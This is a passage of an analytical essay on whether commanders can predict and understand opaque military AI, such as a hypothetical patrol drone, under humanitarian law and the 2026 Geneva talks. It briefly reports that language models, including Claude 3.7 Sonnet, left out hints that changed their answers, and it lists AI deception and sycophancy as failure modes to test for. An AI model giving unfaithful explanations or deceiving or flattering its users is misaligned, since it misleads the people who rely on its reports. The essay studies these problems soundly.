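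People are better at identifying what influenced them when the influence was noticeable and plausible, as Kovite acknowledges. A soldier who fires after seeing a muzzle flash can probably give the right reason. But Kovite also describes a case from Afghanistan in 2011 in which US soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men building a fighting position, and called in an air attack. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers in that area every day for a week, which probably affected what they saw. The soldiers might not have mentioned those attacks if asked why they thought the sickles were guns.

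Kovite hoped that explainable AI would avoid these faults and be more transparent than people. But later experiments found that language models also leave out influences when they explain their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, didn't mention most of the hints that had changed its answers. The experiments on people and models are reason to be cautious about the explanations of both, but they don't show that either gives better ones.

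The double-standard argument is a good reply to those who would reject a weapon merely because it is opaque. It is less useful for judging whether a commander can predict what the weapon will do, because commanders can predict soldiers' behavior in several ways that don't depend on the soldiers' explanations.

### What commanders know about soldiers

Commanders can predict soldiers partly because they are people too. An officer who has been tired and frightened can guess that a patrol under attack every day will start to see weapons everywhere. The same habit of reasoning from human experience misleads people about machines. In the StarCraft study, participants said the AI was "scared of the big enemies", although it had no fear. One thought it was going for the largest enemy when it was attacking the nearest. Others understood the correct explanation of a failure but rejected it because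 no person would fail that way. Druce and colleagues found these false ideas surprisingly hard to correct.

Armies also train soldiers to obey orders and punish them if they don't. The threat of a court martial gives a soldier a reason to follow the rules even in a situation that no exercise has covered. The drone's network has no such reason, so its behaviour in that situation depends on whatever its training produced. Punishment doesn't always work, though, and armies can test a network on far more situations than they can put a recruit through. Engineers can show the drone's network 3,000 pictures overnight.

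William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that people can identify, understand, forgive and learn from a human error. When an AI makes a mistake, he argues, they may not find out what went wrong in time, or ever.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, recalls a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. He could also list the reports that had misled him, so other platoon leaders can learn from the mistake. Ramos thinks that AI could have helped by flagging contradictions in those reports, but that a person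 should still make the decision to kill in close ground combat.

Boothby's contrast depends on what the machine records. Investigators can't rerun Ramos's decision, leaving out the snipers' report, to see whether he would still have given the order, but they can rerun the drone's decision if it saved the picture. Without a recording, Boothby is more likely to be right. His point about forgiveness doesn't depend on records, since even with a perfect log of the network's calculations, the victims' families would have nobody who could apologise for its mistake.

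Another objection is that every copy of a machine may share the same error. Suppose 500 soldiers guard 500 checkpoints, and an enemy learns that one of them never looks under tarpaulins. The enemy can get past that soldier's checkpoint. If copies of the same network guard all 500 and have that weakness, the enemy can get past every one. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it removes the differences in thinking that let some people notice what a shared model misses.

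Soldiers can share errors too. The men who mistook sickles for guns had been through the same week of attacks. Using copies of one network also has an advantage, because engineers can send a correction to all 500 checkpoints overnight, while an army has to retrain its guards one by one. But someone has to discover the weakness first, and by then the enemy may have used it at every checkpoint.

### Handlers and dogs

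If commanders predict soldiers mostly from experience with them, they might learn to predict machines the same way. Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* develops this idea, proposing that soldiers work with opaque systems as handlers work with military dogs. A handler can't see into the dog's mind and knows that it may disobey. But after months together, the handler can often sense when it is about to misbehave.

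Wood thinks that handlers need to know how their animals were trained. His example is two Labradors that have both learned to fetch. A hunting dog will bolt after the object with little regard for obstacles, while a guide dog will first make sure that its owner is safe. Someone who had only seen that both dogs fetch reliably would not expect this difference.

Future handlers would therefore join the AI's training, where they would study its data, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and could refuse. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining. They would also be responsible for what the system did, just as a dog's handler is responsible if the dog bites someone.

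This could work well for the patrol drone. A handler who had tried to fool the network during training might have shown it lorries on mud or pipes on a lorry, and discovered those mistakes before anyone launched the drone. She could also draw on that knowledge in seconds, while an explanation might not be available that quickly. The StarCraft study supports this part of the proposal, since its participants learned to avoid an AI's weaknesses after guided practice. But Wood only sketches the proposal, and he cites no trial in which handlers predicted a military AI better than ordinary users did.

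He also concedes in a footnote that dog owners trust their pets but are not always good at predicting them, so handlers would need some technical knowledge as well. A gut feeling can grow stronger without becoming more accurate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is reliable only where events follow regular patterns and people have had enough chance to learn them. A dog's handler sees what the dog does, but a handler whose drone has no radio link may never learn whether it hit a tank or a lorry, so twenty such flights would teach her very little.

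Familiarity can also lead handlers to risk their lives for a machine. Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, even though robots are sent to keep soldiers out of danger. He suggests pairing each handler with a program that the army can load onto any aircraft, so that she can sacrifice the aircraft and keep the program. But a program that moves so easily can also run on many aircraft at once. Wood accepts that a networked system, unlike a dog, can spread one mistake across many platforms, and he wants handlers to keep closer control for that reason, but a handler who knows one drone well can't watch two hundred copies of it.

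### When the software changes

A dog's habits change slowly, but an update can change a network overnight. Suppose a handler has learned what the test engineer knew, that the network is right 75% of the time in glare and 99.4% of the time otherwise. An update then fixes the problem with glare but creates an equally bad one with rain. A tenth of cases involve glare, another tenth involve rain, and the two never occur together. The network is still right 97% of the time overall. If the handler keeps making her old forecasts, her Brier score is:

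glare: 0.9944 × (1 − 0.75)² + 0.0056 × (0 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.0653

rain: 0.75 × (1 − 0.9944)² + 0.25 × (0 − 0.9944)² ≈ 0.2472

other conditions: ≈ 0.0055

overall: 0.10 × 0.0653 + 0.10 × 0.2472 + 0.80 × 0.0055 ≈ 0.0357

She scored 0.0237 before the update, but she now does worse than the staff officer, who scores 0.0291 by always saying 97%, without knowing anything about either version. She will also ground the drone in low sun, when it works well, and fly it confidently in the rain.

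She can learn the new pattern, but this takes time. If the drone flies once a day and it rains on one day in ten, she will see about three rainy flights in a month. If the supplier sends an update every month, she will have just begun to suspect that rain is the cause when the next version arrives.

Armies could reduce the problem. Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same recorded pictures and show the handler every picture on which they disagree, so that she knows about those changes from the start. This would reveal the trouble with rain only if some of the recordings contained rain. The army could also keep one version for a whole campaign, which would keep the handler's experience useful but leave known faults unfixed. If the enemy has found one of those faults, the army may have to install the new version at once and treat an experienced handler as a beginner.

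Language-model agents are harder to get to know. Their tasks vary much more than a patrol does, and the notes they keep can change their behaviour even between updates. When the supplier replaces the model, an officer who has worked with the old one for a year may have to start again. She may not realise this, because the new model could write in the same polite, confident style as the old one.

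## How much prediction and understanding the rules require

The fourth premise of the argument against military AI is that people can't direct a system safely or lawfully if they can neither foresee nor understand its decisions. Whether that is true depends partly on how much foresight the law demands. Some of the main rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces may fight, require forecasting what an attack will do, although the law doesn't list predictability as a requirement.

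### Three judgements before an attack

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking the target again or choosing a different weapon. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, commanders judge proportionality by weighing the harm that "may be expected" against the advantage "anticipated". They have to rely on a forecast because they can't know the actual harm until after the attack.

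Each rule requires a different forecast about the patrol drone. For distinction, the commander needs to know how well the network separates tanks from farm lorries in the conditions the drone will face. For proportionality, she needs to estimate how many civilians the drone is likely to kill or injure, including people standing near a real tank. For precautions, she needs to know what makes mistakes more likely. The staff officer's overall figure of 97% helps a little with the first two but not with the third, because she won't think to ground the drone in low sun unless someone has told her that glare causes mistakes.

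At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, researchers from Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security called predictability an "implicit operational necessity", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They reasoned that the duties of precaution and proportionality rest on the assumption that attackers can foresee the effects of an attack.

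The forecast doesn't have to be right. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation describes the legal standard as "prospective and not of perfect prediction". In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly expected a Soviet advance that never came, though it convicted him of other crimes. A commander whose drone hits a lorry full of pipes has not necessarily broken the law, but she needs some reasonable basis for having expected that it wouldn't. A test record could provide one even if nobody understands the network.

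It is less clear what she has to forecast. If the two-hour patrol counts as one attack, an estimate for the patrol might be enough. If every missile is a separate attack, someone may have to judge each one, which nobody can do if the drone has no radio link.

### What a weapon review examines

A weapon review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon before fielding it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Not every state has joined the Protocol. Ukraine told the Geneva talks that some states that haven't joined review weapons effectively, while some that have joined have no review procedure.

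William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, explains in his Lieber Institute essay that reviewers consider only the circumstances in which the armed forces intend to use the weapon. If those circumstances change, the forces need new legal advice. For an AI system, he wants tests to reproduce the type, source and quantity of data it will receive, and the tasks it will perform. A review of the patrol drone based on trials in open country would therefore not cover its use over a market town.

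Commanders can normally assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful within the limits the review sets. This makes a mistake in the review more serious, because the people using the weapon have little reason to review it again.

Boothby also wants testers to have a list of everything that could make an AI system perform badly, and to test for all of it. He mentions bias, hacking, deception by the AI, corrupted software and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Testers can use these as categories, but they can't list every case in each one.

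A supplier who updates the drone's software by retraining its network every month could change which lorries it fires on. The text that states agreed at the Geneva talks gives no common standard for when such a change requires a new review. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, where states hold those talks, called on states to review changes with a "significant impact" on how a weapon selects targets or on its expected effects. Britain preferred "material impact", saying reviewers were more used to that term. France later listed reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from the group's final report.

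### The ICRC's proposed ban

In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Because this wording refers to a weapon's effects rather than its inner workings, a commander might satisfy it with a drone run by an opaque neural network by confining the drone to a small area where scouts have found no civilians. The proposed ban also covers how a weapon is used, so it could still prohibit flying the same drone over a town.

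The word "explained" adds a requirement that prediction doesn't meet. Suppose the drone has an excellent test record but saves no pictures. Its commander can forecast its error rate quite well, but nobody can explain why it hit a particular lorry.

The main difficulty is the word "sufficiently". Without it, the ban would cover every weapon, because artillery shells also land in unexpected places. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who addressed the Geneva talks in 2016, said in remarks published by IEET that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable. With it, somebody has to decide how much prediction and understanding is enough. Blanchard and colleagues also object that predictability is a spectrum with no obvious place to draw a line. The drone has a 63% chance of wrongly attacking a civilian vehicle on a full patrol and about 6% on a short one, and the ICRC's wording doesn't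 settle whether either is acceptable.

Vague terms are common in law. "Excessive" and "feasible" are vague too, and lawyers have clarified them by arguing over real attacks. But lawyers have few attacks involving autonomous weapons to argue over, and armies keep many of the details secret.

### Good results from an unknown method

In June 2026, after a US Cyber Command legal conference, Boothby published ten questions about AI and the law. In one, he asks whether good test results are enough to justify using a system if nobody knows how it turns its input into its output. He worries that the system may have reached the right answers for the wrong reasons, and that the same reasoning could later produce a disastrous answer.

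The network that relied on churned mud would be such a system. Suppose its engineers think there is a 20% chance that it relies on mud. They test it on 3,000 more photographs, in which every tank is on mud and every lorry is on a road, and it classifies them all correctly. The engineers should still think the chance is 20%, because a network that relies on mud would pass this test as easily as one that recognises tanks. They would learn far more by testing it on a single photograph of a lorry on mud.

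Good test results are therefore evidence only against the faults that the tests could have exposed. That may be enough for a drone that will meet only the conditions it was tested in, because making the right decision for the wrong reason does no harm until conditions change. It will seldom be enough for a system facing an enemy who looks for its weak points. In both cases, the law governs what the weapon does.

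Boothby's first question shows how easy it is to confuse explanation with prediction. He asks whether a process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome, then restates the issue as whether a process is lawful if nobody can predict its outcome. The question about prediction fits the law better. Additional Protocol I forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires, and a commander may be able to limit the effects of a weapon she can't explain.

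He also asks about systems made of several linked AIs. If each of five agents passes on a correct result 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all five results are correct about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). But the third agent receives whatever the second one writes, including summaries unlike anything in its own tests. An army would therefore have to test the whole chain, because separate reviews of the five agents could miss errors that appear only when they work together.

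Boothby notes that a law permitting only explainable systems could prohibit capabilities that already partly exist. He expects states fighting for survival to pursue such weapons vigorously. He thinks they will probably treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and suggests that they set a minimum score for each use of AI and test systems against it. Most uses of force would need a high or very high score, and he suggests that a decision to use nuclear weapons might need ten out of ten.

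Testing can't provide a ten, because a system's true failure rate may be above zero no matter how many trials it completes without a failure. If Boothby's suggestion became a rule, no system whose trustworthiness is judged by tests could qualify to make that decision.

He separately asks whether an unexplained recommendation taints the decision of the person who relies on it. He answers that a commander may use an adviser that her state has reviewed and issued, within the limits the review sets. His answer is clearer about whether she may consult the adviser than about how closely she has to check its recommendations.

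### Ways of setting a threshold

Wallach proposed weighing unpredictability against destructive power. He used the common definition of risk:

risk = probability of the event × its consequences

Suppose an autonomous machine gun has a 1-in-1,000 chance per mission of wrongly opening fire, and would kill three people if it did. That is an expected 0.003 deaths per mission. An autonomous nuclear missile that would kill a million people has the same expected deaths only if its chance of a wrongful launch is 3 in a billion. Showing this by testing would take about a billion trials without a failure. Wallach concluded that states must prohibit autonomous systems that can launch nuclear weapons, and should prohibit most other lethal autonomous weapons, perhaps with a few exceptions. He also called it foolhardy to deploy systems that can rewrite their own programming.

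The calculation supports his conclusion about nuclear weapons better than his broader one. A small weapon with a low error rate can carry less risk, as he defines it, than the artillery an army would otherwise use.

Another test, from British safety law, requires companies to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Blanchard and colleagues describe it as dividing risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A company may run a tolerable risk only if reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth. British regulators have suggested that a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

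ALARP is useful for the patrol drone because it can require improvements before anyone agrees on a final number. Grounding the drone in low sun prevents five-sixths of its mistakes and gives up a tenth of its decisions, so an army applying the test would have to do it, unless the enemy started driving at dawn, when the drone would be grounded. The test would also have made it hard to justify leaving Patriot's known misclassifications uncorrected. But it still needs an upper limit, and an army can't simply adopt figures meant for people who live near a chemical plant and use them in a war. Civilians under the drone may also gain nothing from its mission, whereas society shares in a factory's benefits.

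### The risk matrix applied

Blanchard and colleagues propose a risk matrix, a common tool in risk analysis. An assessor chooses how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, then reads off a rating.

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
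| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Suppose an assessor counts a wrongful attack on one civilian vehicle as serious harm. The full patrol has a 63% chance of at least one such attack, so its risk is rated extreme. Excluding the market town reduces the chance to 22% and the rating to high. The short patrol has a 6% chance, which is rated negligible. If the army flies sixteen short patrols to search as much ground as one full patrol, each is still rated negligible, although together they have the same 63% chance of at least one wrongful attack. The rating therefore depends on whether the assessor considers one flight or a whole campaign, and an army could keep every rating low by dividing its operations into small enough pieces.

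The assessor also uses judgement to choose the severity level. If the assessor calls the same attack moderate, the rating for the full patrol falls from extreme to high, and the rating for the patrol without the town falls from high to low.

The matrix works less well for advice on nuclear use. The harm is clearly major, but the likelihood that a model will recommend a strike depends heavily on how one asks. GPT-5.2 recommended a strike in under 2% of Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, which gives a rating of low, and in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, which gives a rating of extreme. Neither figure is the chance of a nuclear war, since a leader would have to accept the advice.

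Even reliable figures wouldn't fix this, because a 19% chance of a nuclear strike and a one-in-a-million chance both fall in the first column and are both rated low risk. Blanchard and colleagues call the matrix a starting point and suggest continuous scales as one improvement. They also recommend raising a rating when the knowledge behind it is weak. Moving nuclear advice one column to the right for this reason would raise its rating from low to high, but an army could still accept a high risk. Wallach's multiplication works better here because it keeps the difference between rare and very rare disasters.

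A rating doesn't show how much risk people should accept. For that, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which in simplified notation is:

weight = (I × V₁) / (C × V₂)

*I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, *C* is how important the military aim is in the particular case, and V₁ and V₂ are the general values of the principle and the aim. A higher result favours the principle. Suppose the two values are equal and the drone's interference scores 4. If the aim's importance scores 2, the result is 2, and protecting civilians comes first. If the nation's survival is at stake and the aim's importance scores 16, the result falls to 0.25, even though the drone's error rate is the same.

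Blanchard and colleagues don't assign numbers, partly because the numbers would look arbitrary. They want a forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, among others, to decide how much risk is acceptable, but they acknowledge that it is hard to define an international community that could do this. Without such a forum, each army would put its own numbers into the formula, and armies tend to rate their own aims highly.

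### American rules and a supplier's judgement

The January 2023 version of the US military's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no numerical threshold for prediction or understanding. A human need not be in the loop. The directive calls for realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. A system should stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it should stop or get input from an operator. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

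These duties apply only to weapons that fit the directive's categories. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If officials disagree about whether a set of software agents is an autonomous weapon, they may also disagree about whether it needs the extra approval.

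The Pentagon has revised its separate doctrine on how to select targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the revision, approved in April 2026, envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The document acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is consistent with the doctrine if the official meant current practice and the doctrine describes the future.

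AI companies can also refuse to sell a model for uses they consider too risky. LB.ua reported that Dario Amodei said today's leading systems are not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. His statement deserves some weight, because a company head has little commercial reason to understate what his products can do. But it doesn't cover advice, such as the target lists that his company's model reportedly helped Maven produce.

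### The wording in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The December 2025 draft from these discussions would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This is narrower than the ICRC's proposal because it doesn't require anyone to explain the effects. Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks would count towards meeting the requirement. These same limits made the patrol drone's effects easier to foresee. Another clause would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning.

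By the last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the text also contained a paragraph requiring weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Mexico, Peru and Spain supported these terms. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with such weapons, called requiring predictability and reliability common sense, since any responsible user would want both. Other states worried about how strict the standard would be. Australia, France, Singapore and Japan wanted to insert "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". Britain also pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning.

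The Utrecht researchers suggested avoiding the labels and putting their substance into other paragraphs. A duty to anticipate a weapon's effects already requires the ability to predict them, and a new duty to keep operational logs would make the weapon's actions traceable. The logging duty would be easier to check than a duty to be "explainable", because an inspector can see whether a log exists.

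The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, records what some states thought was missing. France named reviews of modified systems, limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, the technical characteristics of tests, and ways of putting accountability into practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Several of the missing subjects concern how a weapon's past record can stop being a good guide to its future behaviour.

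### States that oppose binding rules

Russia told the same meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It added that these weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Humanitarian law does already apply in full, but states can all accept this and still disagree about how good a forecast the law requires.

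According to a separate United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and that the work should not lead to a binding instrument. It also said that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Turkey, like other states, has a commercial and military interest in keeping these private, but without them outsiders couldn't search a network for a clue like the mud.

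India wanted the talks to continue without impeding legitimate research or stigmatising new technology, and it asked others to recognise that states face different threats. It didn't reject new rules outright. The United States said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when to review modified ones.

The review conference met in November 2026. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so a single state can block them. The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reported.

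The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Its working paper for the September session, ICRC (2026), had also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank meets that test, but a farm lorry becomes a lawful target only through its use, such as carrying ammunition. The patrol drone's makers would then no longer need a network that can judge what a lorry is being used for. It is much harder to predict whether a network can do that than whether it can recognise a tank.
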